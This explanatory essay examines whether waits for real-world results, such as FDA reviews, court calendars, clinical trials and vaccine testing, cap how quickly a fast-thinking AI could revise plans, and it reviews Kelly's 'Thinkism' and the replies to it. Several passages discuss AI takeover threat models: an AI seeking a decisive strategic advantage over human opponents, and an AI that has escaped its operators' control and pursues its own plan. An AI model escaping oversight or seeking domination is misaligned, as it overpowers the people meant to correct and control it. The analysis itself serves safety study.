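# Real-world feedback delays as a limit on how fast an AI can revise its plans

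## The argument and the terms it uses

A computer program that thinks many times faster than a person still has to wait for the results of its actions in the world. Cells take hours or days to divide, a factory needs months to retool, and a court hears a case when its calendar allows. Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that these delays limit how quickly an AI could find and correct mistakes in its plans, and therefore how quickly it could use its planning skill to gain new technology, money or power. Critics reply that a good enough planner would make few mistakes, or would find ways to learn without waiting. The disagreement bears on a central question in AI safety (the study of how to keep such systems from doing harm), which is whether a very capable AI could overpower its human opponents before they had time to respond.

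### One round of a plan

Suppose a company wants to sell a new drug in the United States and leaves the planning to an AI. The plan needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that reviews medicines. The AI first decides what to do. It analyses the trial data, chooses which use of the drug to seek approval for, and writes the application. Then it acts by submitting it. The FDA expects a complete application, including the full report of the large late-stage trial, so the AI cannot submit a rough draft to see how the agency responds.

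After a company applies for approval of a new drug, it waits for the FDA to act. *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027* commits the agency to acting on 90 percent of standard applications for new kinds of drug within ten months, and on 90 percent of priority applications within six. Both periods start only after a 60-day filing period, so the wait is about a year for a standard application and eight months for a priority one. The company gets some feedback in the meantime. Within 74 days the agency writes to it about problems found at filing, around the middle of the review a project manager calls about the significant issues so far, and a meeting follows late in the review. The company may send new material in reply, but a major amendment can push the goal date back by three months.

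The AI observes the result at the end. If the agency cannot approve the drug, it sends a "complete response letter". This letter ends the review cycle under the rule in FDA's *Applications for Approval to Market a New Drug* (2008), and a resubmission starts a new one. According to FDA, most of these letters concern safety and efficacy, manufacturing deficiencies, or bioequivalence (whether a product acts in the body like the one it is meant to match). The AI reads the letter, works out what went wrong, revises the file and resubmits it. The agency sorts resubmissions into two classes and aims to answer one class within two months and the other within six.

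Suppose, to use invented but plausible numbers, that human staff would spend three months preparing the first file and three more answering the letter, and that the agency takes twelve months for the first cycle and six for the second. The plan then takes two years. An AI that does the staff's work a thousand times faster cuts their six months to under five hours, but the plan still takes a year and a half. If the letter calls for another clinical trial, the company must also recruit patients, treat them and see how they fare, and faster thinking does not make a tumour shrink or return sooner.

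A *round* is one full cycle of deciding, acting, waiting, observing, and revising a plan. *Thinking time* is the part of a round spent deciding and interpreting, which a faster mind can shorten. *Feedback latency* is the wall-clock time between taking an action and learning its result well enough to revise the plan. One action can have several latencies. In the example, the company may learn of a manufacturing fault from the mid-review call, months before the verdict, and can start to repair it while still knowing nothing about the rest of the result.

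*Serial depth* is the smallest number of rounds that must happen in sequence because each needs the result of the one before. If a company submits files on five unrelated drugs on the same day, it goes through five reviews, but the serial depth is one because no review depends on another. If a company must read the letter about its first file before it can write its second, the serial depth is two.

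The last two terms concern what a planner can do before it acts. A *prior* is what an agent believes, and how strongly, before it sees the result of an action. In 2025 the FDA published more than 200 of its past complete response letters. An applicant who has studied them all has a better prior about what the agency will accept than one who has read none, and may need one round of review instead of three. A *simulation* is a model that a planner runs in place of the real system, to test a plan without waiting for real-world results. The AI in the example might have a copy of itself act as the reviewer and look for flaws in the draft before any official sees it.

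### The premises

A drug company with a rejected file loses time and money. Much more is at stake when the planner is an AI whose aims conflict with those of the people around it. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a position strong enough for one actor to dominate all its rivals; EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a wiki entry that points readers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), puts it as superiority sufficient for "complete world domination". The entry adds that the notion is relative to the agent's situation, since a technology that would have won the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Rivals improve too, so an actor that wants such a position has to gain ground faster than they can copy or counter it. An AI that could try a strategy on real banks, factories and governments, learn what failed and try again a hundred times in an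 afternoon would face opponents who had barely noticed the first attempt. An AI that needs three weeks to learn whether its first step worked gives its opponents the same three weeks. (It could do catastrophic harm without any such position, for instance in an attack that destroyed it along with its victims, so a limit on the one is not automatically a limit on the other.)

The argument that delay sets a limit has four premises and a conclusion.

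1. Plans for acting on people and physical systems contain errors that only results reveal.
2. Results arrive after delays.
3. Thinking faster does not shorten those delays.
4. Correcting the errors takes several rounds in sequence.
5. So the calendar time of such a plan has a floor, however fast the planner thinks.

Suppose a plan has serial depth *n*, and round *i* has thinking time *tᵢ* and feedback latency *Lᵢ*. The calendar time is *T* = (*t*₁ + *L*₁) + … + (*tₙ* + *Lₙ*). For an infinitely fast mind, every *tᵢ* is zero, so the calendar time is *L*₁ + … + *Lₙ*, which is the floor. For the drug, the floor is 12 + 6 = 18 months.

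Drug reviews also offer a rough measure of the first premise. FDA's preliminary figures show that it approved 76 percent of priority applications and 68 percent of standard ones from fiscal 2024 in the first review cycle. *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2024* gives 77 and 56 percent for the year before, and notes that some applications win approval only several years after FDA receives them. So roughly a quarter to two fifths of these plans failed at the first attempt, though the companies had strong reasons to get them right and could meet FDA's reviewers beforehand. An expert quoted in *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026) calls failures "first and foremost, sources of knowledge", which restates the first premise.

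The figures support the premise only in part. They count errors that the companies did not foresee, and a sharper applicant might have caught some of these, such as a badly run production line, without a letter. Most standard applications also succeeded on the first try. The premise concerns errors that even the best available foresight would miss, and nobody knows how many errors a mind much better than any applicant's would miss.

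The third premise is safe if read narrowly, since thinking faster does not speed up the processes in a cell. But a fast thinker may have time to find a different test that returns an answer sooner, and ruling that out requires a further argument. The argument depends most on the fourth premise. A plan that works at the first attempt takes at least one latency, while a plan that needs ten revisions, each dependent on the last, takes at least eleven.

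The conclusion is about a plan, while an agent usually cares about a goal. An AI that wants money can drop the drug and sell software, where test results come back in seconds. The five lines are also consistent with a floor of either an hour or a century, so the argument's strength in a given case depends on facts about the systems on which the plan has to work.

### Kelly's "Thinkism" and later statements

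The best-known early version of the argument is *Thinkism*, an essay that Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, posted on his blog, The Technium, in September 2008. Kelly was answering people who expected a "Singularity", a point at which self-improving machines drive progress so fast that nobody can imagine what comes after. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was the most prominent of them, and the usual predicted date was 2045.

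Kelly asks the reader to suppose that a machine plainly smarter than any human appears on the web on Kurzweil's 97th birthday, 12 February 2045. He thinks "not much" would happen the next day. He contrasts this with a scenario from the Singularity Institute, a research group devoted to the subject, in which the AI takes over all the unused computing power on the internet within hours. In a few more hours it solves the protein folding problem for artificial proteins, which means working out the shape a protein will take. It then emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories that make protein fragments. Two days later a courier delivers a set of proteins that, once mixed, assemble themselves into a tiny device that can build more advanced devices.

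Kelly thinks that the people who find this plausible confuse intelligence with work. He uses the term "thinkism" for their belief that solving a problem only takes thinking about it cleverly enough. His first counterexample is medicine. He writes that no intelligence could learn how a cell ages, or how telomeres (the caps at the ends of chromosomes) fall off, by reading and contemplating all the scientific literature in the world. That knowledge has to come from experiments on living things, which take years, months, or at least days, even if the thinking is instant. He also argues that nobody could think over every past experiment in nuclear fission and come up with working fusion in a day.

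The second main example is the particle collider. Kelly argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without one, because there is nothing to observe until someone builds a very large and intricate machine. The delay here comes from years of construction rather than from a slow cell culture, but it affects a planner with a deadline in much the same way.

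Kelly also considers the objection that an AI could run its experiments on a computer. He agrees that people will one day simulate an atom or a cell many times faster than the real thing. But he argues that such models must be tested against what they represent, and that this testing "has to take place in calendar time to match the rate of their targets". Simulation therefore moves the wait to an earlier stage. Whether it also shortens the wait depends on how often the models must be checked, which Kelly leaves open.

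Kelly concedes that a super AI would speed up science and ask questions that no human would ask. He still concludes that the reader "can relax" and need not worry about the Singularity within a lifetime, but his reasons don't establish this. He says that curing death would need "many generations" of experiments on living organisms but does not estimate how many, or how long each would last. Ten successive year-long experiments would take a decade, and a hundred would take a century. His conclusion holds only if the total is closer to a century, and his essay contains no evidence that it is.

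The scenario Kelly attacks already includes a delay, the two days the courier takes. It has only one slow round, in which the proteins do what the AI predicted the first time anyone mixes them. So both sides agree that an AI would have to wait for real-world processes, but they disagree about how many times.

Later writers have mostly argued about that number and the length of each wait. *Think Twice* (2013), a blogger's reply to Kelly, proposes that an AI could choose more useful experiments and run them faster, more efficiently and in parallel. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, sides partly with Kelly. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he lists the "speed of the outside world" among the limits on very intelligent machines, and infers that a project such as a cancer cure may have a minimum duration that more intelligence cannot reduce. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing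 for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) expects a smaller speed-up in fields that depend on slow or costly experiments. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity, accept that experiments involve waiting but hold that better thinking can replace many of them. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) addresses a related concern, that AI systems will run short of data to learn from, and concludes that this would slow their rapid self-improvement without stopping it.

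### What the argument does not claim

People often confuse the argument with the prediction that AI will never become very capable. Kelly kept the two separate in 2008. He saw nothing in the makeup of the universe that would prevent a machine as smart as a person, thought a smarter one probable, and bet that it would come from Google. He disputed AI's capability itself only later, when *The AI Cargo Cult* (Kelly, 2017) described superhuman AI as a myth. The two claims depend on different evidence. A program that proves hard theorems is evidence against doubts about AI's abilities, but it has no bearing on the minimum time set by real-world feedback, because a computer can check a proof without waiting for a cell or an official to respond.

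The argument about feedback delays does not depend on the world being too complex to predict, which Amodei treats as a separate limit called "intrinsic complexity". He gives the example of three bodies moving under one another's gravity, which even an extremely powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead than today's computers can. Either limit can exist without the other. A helmsman cannot predict the next gust but feels it at once and corrects for it, so unpredictability does little harm when feedback is fast. A drug trial may follow perfectly regular biology and still keep its sponsor waiting years for results.

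A third related claim is that society will be slow to adopt AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a version of it in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, where they describe a long causal chain between a gain in AI's abilities and its effects on society, and argue that both benefits and risks arise when people deploy a system. Their claim is about hospitals, firms and governments deciding whether to use AI and learning how. The argument from feedback latency applies even when no such decision is needed, as with an AI that has already escaped its operators' control and is pursuing its own plan. That AI would still have to wait for its suppliers to deliver and its experiments to finish.

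## Where delays come from, and which can be shortened

A plan's minimum calendar time is the sum of its feedback delays, so shortening those delays lowers it. Some delays come from chemistry and biology. Others come from a crowded court calendar, a legal notice period or a board that meets once a quarter, and one wait often has several causes. A company that waits six years for a decision on a drug spends part of that time recruiting patients, part observing them, and part waiting for regulators to review the application. Money, political authority or a better instrument can shorten some of those parts a great deal and others hardly at all.

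### Physical and biological processes

Some delays come from physical processes, such as cells dividing, concrete curing, or a chip factory building up a silicon wafer layer by layer, which takes weeks or months. Amodei, who worked in biology before he ran an AI company, gives rough figures for that field. Experiments that depend on growing bacteria or other cells may take several days and sometimes weeks, and he sees no clear way to speed them up. Animal experiments can take months, and human studies often take years, or decades if they examine long-term health.

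Adding staff does little to shorten a step of this kind, but engineers can sometimes replace it with a faster one. Makers of traditional vaccines grow living organisms or cells, and *New Vaccine Platforms* gives production times of six months for a flu vaccine and up to three years for combination vaccines against five or six diseases. Makers of mRNA vaccines, which carry the genetic instructions for one piece of a virus, skip this growing stage and synthesise the instructions in a reaction vessel. In 2023 the FDA recommended a new strain for Covid-19 vaccines on 15 June, and the public could get the updated shots by 14 September. The recipient's body still needs two to three weeks to build a full immune response, whichever method the manufacturer uses.

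A process that takes a fixed time sets a minimum delay only for plans that use it. Amodei accepts this for the longer run, when researchers might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals. But developing a new method takes its own rounds of experiments. Researchers had worked on mRNA for decades, for example, before the first mRNA vaccines were authorized in 2020.

### Queues

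In the year to June 2026, the median civil case that went to trial in a US federal court did so 33.7 months after filing, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile* (2026). Most cases end sooner, for example by settlement or dismissal, and the median for all civil cases was 6.9 months. The trial itself is short compared with the wait for it, during which the lawyers exchange evidence, argue motions and then need a place on a judge's calendar. Judges had an average of 847 pending cases each and completed an average of 15 trials that year.

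The evidence that adding judges shortens court delays is mixed. After Texas created new courts in Harris County, which includes Houston, judges there ruled substantially faster on several kinds of pretrial motion, according to a study by the analytics firm Lex Machina reported in Legal Newsline. In the federal courts, vacancies fell from 783 judge-months a year to 262 between 2021 and 2026, yet the median wait for trial rose from 28.3 months to 33.7. Cases left over from the pandemic may explain part of the longer wait.

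The differences between courts are larger than either change. U.S. Courts' *Time Intervals from Filing Date to Beginning Date for Completed Civil Trials* (2025) gives a median wait for trial of 15.6 months in the Eastern District of Virginia and 66.8 months in the Eastern District of California, though each figure comes from fewer than thirty trials. Both courts apply the same federal rules of procedure, so caseload and local practice must account for much of the gap. A plaintiff who can choose where to sue can choose a court with a shorter wait. Waits can also fall quickly. In the county courts of England and Wales, the median larger claim reached trial in 54.3 weeks in early 2026, nearly 11 weeks sooner than a year before, according to Legal Futures' *County court delays continue to fall, figures show* (2026).

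Power plants also wait in a queue to connect to the US transmission network. The developer files a request, and the grid operator studies how the plant would affect the lines. Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* (2025) found that the typical project built in 2024 had taken 55 months from request to commercial operation, up from 36 months in 2015 and 22 in 2008. The next edition, as summarised by the American Public Power Association, put the figure for 2025 at more than five years. The wait may have started to shorten since then. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) reports a median of 4.8 years for projects that started operating in the first half of 2026, down from 5.5.

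Many of the projects in this queue will never be built. By the end of 2025, developers had withdrawn 75 percent of the capacity they requested between 2000 and 2020, and 13 percent was running. Rules affect connection times as much as engineering does. Texas has used a more basic form of grid access since 2012, and projects there connect about two years faster than in the rest of the country, according to a document from the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee. Plants in Texas need the same kinds of transformers and cables, so the rules elsewhere probably cause the extra two years.

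### Procedure

The Senate document describes a bill to extend the Texan approach. Once Congress had passed it, regional grid operators would have 180 days to submit new terms, and the federal energy regulator would have 18 months to write standard terms for everyone else.

Waits like these exist because someone with authority chose a number. The US Administrative Procedure Act generally makes an agency publish a new rule at least 30 days before it takes effect, after a period in which the public can comment on the draft. The losing side in most federal civil cases has 30 days to file an appeal. Elections come on fixed dates. A planner with unlimited money cannot buy a shorter notice period legally, and one that reads every public comment in a second still has to wait for people to write them. But the authority that set the period can usually waive it, and the Act itself lets an agency skip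 the 30 days for "good cause". (A planner willing to break the law does not wait at all, though it then has to reckon with whoever notices.)

### Deliberation, trust and the cost of experiments on people

People also take time to make decisions, whatever the law requires. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions with Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. The best measurement of this kind of delay comes from inside companies. In *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022), CEPI, a foundation that funds vaccine development, examined what it calls "white space", the time between activities when teams hand over work or wait for committee review. Traditional vaccine development contains about 12 months of white space, which developers cut to less than three weeks during the pandemic. They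 removed layers of management and let expert teams make decisions with incomplete data, and Moderna's teams met the chief executive every day.

A chief executive can order that kind of haste, but trust grows more slowly among people whom nobody commands. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give two reasons to expect this in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The first is safety. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a flood of false alarms, so they had good reason to want results from their own wards. The second is the time reorganisation takes. Electric power did not show up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners gained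 little until they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that to learn more than people already know in fields from medicine to economic policy, an AI will probably need to experiment on people or organisations. These experiments can harm their subjects, and they think societies probably will not, and should not, let anyone scale them up rapidly. The potential for harm therefore puts what they call "hard limits" on how fast anyone can learn such things. Their example is self-driving cars, whose makers could enlarge each trial only as far as safety allowed.

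They add that much of an organisation's knowledge is tacit, meaning its members act on it without having written it down. An AI cannot read this knowledge anywhere, so its developers have to learn by trial and error in each sector, and sometimes in each organisation. Privacy concerns make it harder to carry lessons from one to the next.

The social-cost argument depends partly on what people will permit, which changes with the stakes. In 2020 regulators let vaccine makers overlap trial phases that normally follow one another. Many experiments on people also place almost no burden on their subjects. For example, an online shop can show two versions of a page to a million visitors and know by evening which one sells more. The argument is strongest for experiments whose failure would injure someone or wreck an institution, and these are often the most important ones.

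Having to learn tacit knowledge in each firm adds to the work more than to the calendar time. Learning in a thousand firms is a thousand times the work of learning in one, but if the firms let copies of the system in, the copies could learn in all of them during the same months. The learning would then take only as long as it does in one firm.

### Waiting for a clear result

Some delays exist because an observer can learn very little from a single result. Suppose a trial gives a drug to *n* patients and a placebo to *n* others, then compares the average result in the two groups. Results vary between patients, with a standard deviation *σ*, so the two averages would differ even if the drug did nothing. The typical size of that chance difference, the standard error, is *σ*√(2/*n*), so halving it requires four times as many patients.

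Let the drug's true effect be *δ*. By the usual conventions, a trial should have at most a 5 percent chance of finding a difference when the drug does nothing, and an 80 percent chance of finding a real effect of size *δ*. That requires *δ* to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the first condition plus 0.84 for the second). Solving for *n* gives

*n* = 2 × 2.8² × *σ*²/*δ*² ≈ 16 *σ*²/*δ*².

The number of patients a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so a drug half as effective needs four times as many. Suppose patients' blood pressure readings have a standard deviation of 15 points. A trial of a drug that lowers blood pressure by 15 points needs about 16 patients in each group. If the drug lowers it by 5 points, the trial needs about 144 per group, and if it lowers it by 1.5 points, about 1,600. If the hospitals can recruit 50 patients a month, they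 fill the first trial in under a month, the second in about six months and the third in more than five years.

A cancer trial usually cannot finish until a certain number of patients have died. That number again depends on the inverse square of the drug's effect, and is roughly 31/(ln *h*)², where *h* is the death rate with the drug divided by the death rate without it. If patients typically survive 12 months without the drug, a drug that extends this to 15 months has an *h* of about 0.8, and its trial needs about 630 deaths. A drug that extends survival to 24 months has an *h* of 0.5, and its trial needs about 65.

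Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, though he concedes that bureaucracy adds delay. He points out that the average cancer drug extends survival by only a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it does more good than harm. If AI designed much stronger drugs, the trials could be smaller and shorter. Amodei later suggested in an interview that they might take one year.

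Ruxandra Teslo, a genomics researcher who campaigns for faster trials, disputes this in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*. She argues that a better drug improves a trial's chance of success more than its speed. Her example is osteoporosis, a thinning of the bones that mostly affects older women. Researchers can test candidate drugs in a rat experiment that predicts human results unusually well, and 83.7 percent of final-stage osteoporosis trials succeed, against an average of 57.8 percent across diseases. These trials still enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion, and only two candidates remain in late-stage development.

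The sample-size rule explains both her case and Amodei's. Fractures are rare, so even an excellent drug changes the outcome for few participants. If 2 percent of untreated women break a bone during a trial and the drug halves that rate, the trial needs about 2,300 women in each group. If the drug prevents only a quarter of the fractures, it needs nearly 11,000. A stronger drug therefore allows a smaller trial, but the fractures still take time to occur. Sponsors can shorten the wait by enrolling more women, since ten times as many participants will have the same number of fractures in a tenth of the time, as long as the drug starts working at once. This doesn't work for a condition such as ageing, where the benefit itself takes decades to appear.

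### Markets

Financial markets combine very short delays with very long ones. A trader's program receives the result of an order, including the price, within milliseconds. But it can take years to determine statistically whether the program's strategy makes money for any reason other than luck.

Investors measure a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, *S*, which is its average yearly return above the safe interest rate, divided by the standard deviation of the yearly return. After *T* years, that average is about *S*√*T* standard errors above zero. Reaching two standard errors, a common threshold, takes about (2/*S*)² years, which is 16 years for a ratio of 0.5 and four years for a ratio of 1. A firm that makes thousands of small, independent trades a day might achieve a ratio of 10 and would reach that threshold in about two weeks. A fast AI would therefore learn much sooner about fast trading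 than about long-term investment.

A market also changes in response to what people do in it. Dasey, in *AI Acceleration Has Natural Speed Bumps*, notes that if traders believe an AI's forecast of a crash, their own selling may cause one, so a crash would be weak evidence that the forecast was sound. In ordinary commerce, a company sees within seconds that a customer has bought an annual subscription but learns only a year later whether the customer renews. Regulators can also slow a market on purpose. After the Flash Crash of 2010, they added circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply.

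### The Covid-19 vaccines

The first Covid-19 vaccines are the best-recorded case of people shortening almost every kind of delay at once. Scientists in China published the genetic sequence of the virus on 11 January 2020. Two days later Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled the design of their vaccine, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. The rest of the year went to making and testing it. The dates that CEPI collected give these intervals:

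| Stage | Moderna | Pfizer-BioNTech |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence published to first human dose | 65 days | 103 days |
| First human dose to start of final trial | 133 days | 95 days |
| Start of final trial to first authorisation | 144 days | 128 days |
| Total | 342 days | 326 days |

A designer who needed no time at all would have saved Moderna two days out of 342. (The design was quick because researchers had already studied related coronaviruses, which is a matter of prior knowledge.)

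COVID-19 vaccines were developed faster than earlier vaccines mostly because people removed avoidable delays. Final trials took about four months instead of the typical 26 to 48, and filing and review took less than a month instead of twelve. *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race* describes how governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so production did not have to wait for results. Pfizer finished cleaning and finalizing its trial data 22 hours after the last entries, a job that usually takes three to six weeks.

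CEPI estimates that combining the best practice of every developer would cut the total to 250 to 300 days. Laboratory work before the first dose could shrink from 9–14 weeks to 5–7, and filing and review from five weeks to three. CEPI could find only one week to save in the final trial, which averaged 16 weeks. Participants took two doses about a month apart, and then the researchers had to wait for enough of them to catch the disease. AstraZeneca shortened that wait by running trials in Brazil and South Africa, where it expected more cases. Infecting volunteers on purpose would have shortened it further, but the vaccine makers did not do this, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about social cost.

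To reach 100 days, CEPI proposes five weeks to adapt a prepared prototype, eight weeks of testing in people and one week for emergency approval. The regulator would decide based on antibody levels, and evidence that the vaccine prevents illness would come later. Giving two doses 28 days apart and waiting two to three weeks for the immune response would still take six or seven of the eight weeks of testing, which is about the shortest biological wait for a vaccine of this type. Amodei says the mRNA vaccines "arguably should have been approved in ~2 months" instead of nine. He appears to be counting from the first human doses, which implies nearly the same schedule and the same reliance on antibodies.

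China authorised Sinopharm's vaccine on 22 July 2020, based on safety and antibody data. This was 193 days after the virus's genetic sequence appeared and a week after the final trial had begun. The World Health Organization added the vaccine to its emergency list almost ten months later. The Chinese government had shortened the wait for permission, but it still had to wait for the trial to learn how well the vaccine prevented disease.

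### Faster instruments

People who expect intelligence to get around delay often cite the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all of human DNA. If Anyone Builds It notes that its planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, and that it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Improved methods and equipment let researchers map most of the genome in the final two years, but the whole project still took only about 13 percent less time than planned. Reading DNA is also unusually easy to speed up, because laboratories can read millions of fragments independently of one another and don't have to wait for anyone to age or recover from an illness.

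Automated laboratories offer a similar gain for experiments with short reactions. In 2020 chemists at the University of Liverpool described a mobile robot that ran 688 experiments in eight days, choosing each batch based on earlier results, and found a catalyst mixture six times as active as the one it started from. The robot eliminated delays from nights, weekends and handovers, but the reactions took as long as before. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine bacteria that respond to radio signals, so that a fast AI could instruct them directly. That would remove the need for a human technician, but the bacteria would still need time to make their proteins.

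For the first drugs that AI helped to design, such savings stopped at human trials. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the target protein and the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal scarring of the lungs. The company settled on the compound in early 2021, after about 18 months of work. Volunteers took a first tiny dose in November 2021, the standard safety trial began in early 2022, and the first patients started treatment in mid-2023. Insilico published the results in June 2025. The 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for only 12 weeks each, so nearly all of the trial's two years went on recruitment, follow-up, analysis and publication. The largest trials are no quicker. Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib, which its designers found with physics simulations and machine learning, entered final-stage trials in late 2023, and Takeda announced positive results in December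 2025.

### Proxy measures

A *proxy measure* is an early result that people use in place of a later one that matters more. In medicine it is called a surrogate endpoint. Doctors can count cancerous blood cells within weeks, but measuring survival takes years. The FDA approved the leukaemia drug imatinib in 2001 based on blood counts, and deaths later fell enough to show in national statistics.

Proxies also attract investment. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research that found the FDA accepted quick proxies in about 92 percent of approvals for blood cancers and about half of those for solid tumours, and that blood cancers drew 112 percent more private research investment. It also estimated that bringing a therapy to market one year sooner raises investment by 7 to 23 percent.

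But a drug can improve the proxy and harm the patient. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die. When researchers ran a large trial with deaths as the outcome, the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but 63 of 755 patients on two of them died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. In a four-year osteoporosis trial published in 1990, sodium fluoride raised bone density in the spine by 35 percent but did not significantly reduce fractures there. Patients taking it had three times as many fractures elsewhere, probably because the new bone was weak.

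That history bears on Teslo's complaint that getting regulators to accept bone density as a proxy for fractures took 12 years. She blames scattered trial data, poor funding and an opaque approval process, and a better-organised system could surely have been faster. But regulators had a reason to ask for proof. To validate a proxy, researchers must measure both the early sign and the late outcome in the same patients, so they have to wait for the late outcome at least once. After that, every developer can use the early sign instead.

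A capable optimiser would put more pressure on proxies than drug companies do, because the more candidates it searches for the best score on a proxy, the more likely it is to find one that raises the score without helping the patient. This is why Amodei says research on ageing needs markers that are "non-Goodhart-able", a reference to the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people make it a target.

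### New trial rules in 2025 and 2026

The FDA has recently changed several of the rules behind these delays. In February 2026, Prasad and Makary (2026) announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that the agency would normally ask for one large trial plus confirmatory evidence, instead of two large trials. Makary was then the FDA's commissioner, and Prasad headed its centre for vaccines and other biological products. They put the chance that a useless substance passes at 250 in 10,000 with one trial and 6 in 10,000 with two. If 400 useless drugs reached this stage, about ten would pass under the new default and probably none under the old. However, they argue that companies now rarely test useless substances, because laboratory evidence and early signs in patients rule them out first.

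Dropping the second trial probably saves less time than money, since a company that would have run both trials at once finishes no sooner with one. AJMC (2026) notes that cancer and rare-disease drugs already tended to win approval on a single trial, so the change matters mostly for common diseases. BioCentury's *FDA's prosaic single-trial default standard* (2026) casts doubt on Makary's prediction of a surge in drug development.

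Large trials are impossible for treatments made for one patient or a handful. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a "Plausible Mechanism" Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) explains that the FDA introduced a "plausible mechanism" route for these treatments in November 2025 and issued draft guidance on 23 February 2026. Dasey had predicted that regulators would need years to work out what they were approving when an AI designs a different drug combination for each patient. The FDA's draft for individualised therapies took about three months, though BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* reports that many questions remained.

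Other changes aim to shorten the time before a drug is first given to people. In the United States, a company must normally apply to the FDA and satisfy an ethics board before it starts an early trial. Australia lets most such trials start once an ethics committee has approved them and the regulator has received notice, and industry leaders told Teslo that sites there can start dosing about twice as fast. In June 2026 the FDA proposed a pilot in which outside institutions would help companies write and review the plans for first trials in people, according to RAPS's *HHS and FDA propose clinical trial reforms to expedite drug development*. *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (FDA, 2026) set out the scheme, called the Expedited IND pilot, in August, and the agency formally launched it on 15 September, according to Wu's *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*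 (2026). It is too early for results. These reforms can shorten the paperwork before the first dose, but they don't change how quickly patients respond to a drug.

### What money, authority and instruments can do

Money shortens delays caused by scarcity. It pays for trial sites, factory lines and extra participants, and it lets a company begin the next stage before it knows the result of the last. It helps less when the scarce thing is not for sale, such as a place on a federal judge's calendar. Authority can shorten notice periods, reorder queues and lower the standard of proof. With a lower standard of proof, the actor gets permission sooner but still does not know whether the plan works.

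Better instruments save more time in the long run, because a new assay or validated proxy shortens every later round that uses it. They also reduce noise, and by the sample-size rule, a measurement with half the scatter needs a quarter of the patients. But each instrument needs its own rounds of development first. An AI that starts without money, allies or a laboratory also has to spend time acquiring those before it can shorten anything else.

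Some delays remain after all three. The body takes weeks to respond to a vaccine, it takes years to see whether a treatment has changed the course of a slow disease, and nobody can validate a proxy for an outcome that has never occurred. An actor also can't hurry people who are free to refuse until they have seen results. The remaining delay is six or seven weeks for a vaccine that regulators will judge by antibodies, and decades for a drug against ageing, unless someone finds a reliable early sign of its effect.

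## How much faster thinking helps a plan that must wait

Even when nobody can shorten the waits in a plan, an AI gains something by thinking faster. Simple arithmetic shows how much.

### The time formula

When each of a plan's *n* sequential rounds takes the same thinking time *t* and the same feedback latency *L*, the sum of all the rounds simplifies to

*T* = *n* × (*t* + *L*).

A team developing a longer-lasting battery might spend 30 days of each round studying the last results and choosing a new recipe. It must then charge and discharge the new cells for 60 days to learn how well they last. Ten rounds would take 10 × (30 + 60) = 900 days. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster would finish each 30 days of study in 43 minutes, but the project would still take 600 days and a few hours.

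| Speed of thinking | Thinking time per round | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 30 days | 900 days |
| 10 times faster | 3 days | 630 days |
| 100 times faster | 7 hours | 603 days |
| 1,000 times faster | 43 minutes | 600.3 days |
| Infinitely fast | none | 600 days |

The first tenfold increase brings nine tenths of all the time that faster thinking could ever save.

Computer scientists know this pattern as Amdahl's law. Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that can be divided among them. If that part takes a fraction *p* of the original time and runs *s* times faster, the whole program runs 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. As *s* grows, this approaches 1/(1 − *p*). Thinking takes a third of the battery project's time, so faster thinking can make the project at most 1.5 times faster.

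For a plan made of rounds, the same limit is 1 + *t*/*L*, so it depends only on the ratio of people's thinking time *t* to their waiting time *L*. Faster thinking could make a plan up to 366 times faster if each round takes a person a year of thought and a day to check the answer, but would make it less than 0.3 percent faster if each round takes a day of thought and a year of waiting.

Once thinking takes almost no time, the total time is *n* × *L*, and the team can reduce it only by shortening the waits or running fewer sequential rounds. Halving either the wait or the number of rounds brings the battery project down to 300 days. Even faster thinking helps only if the AI uses it to shorten the waits or reduce the number of rounds.

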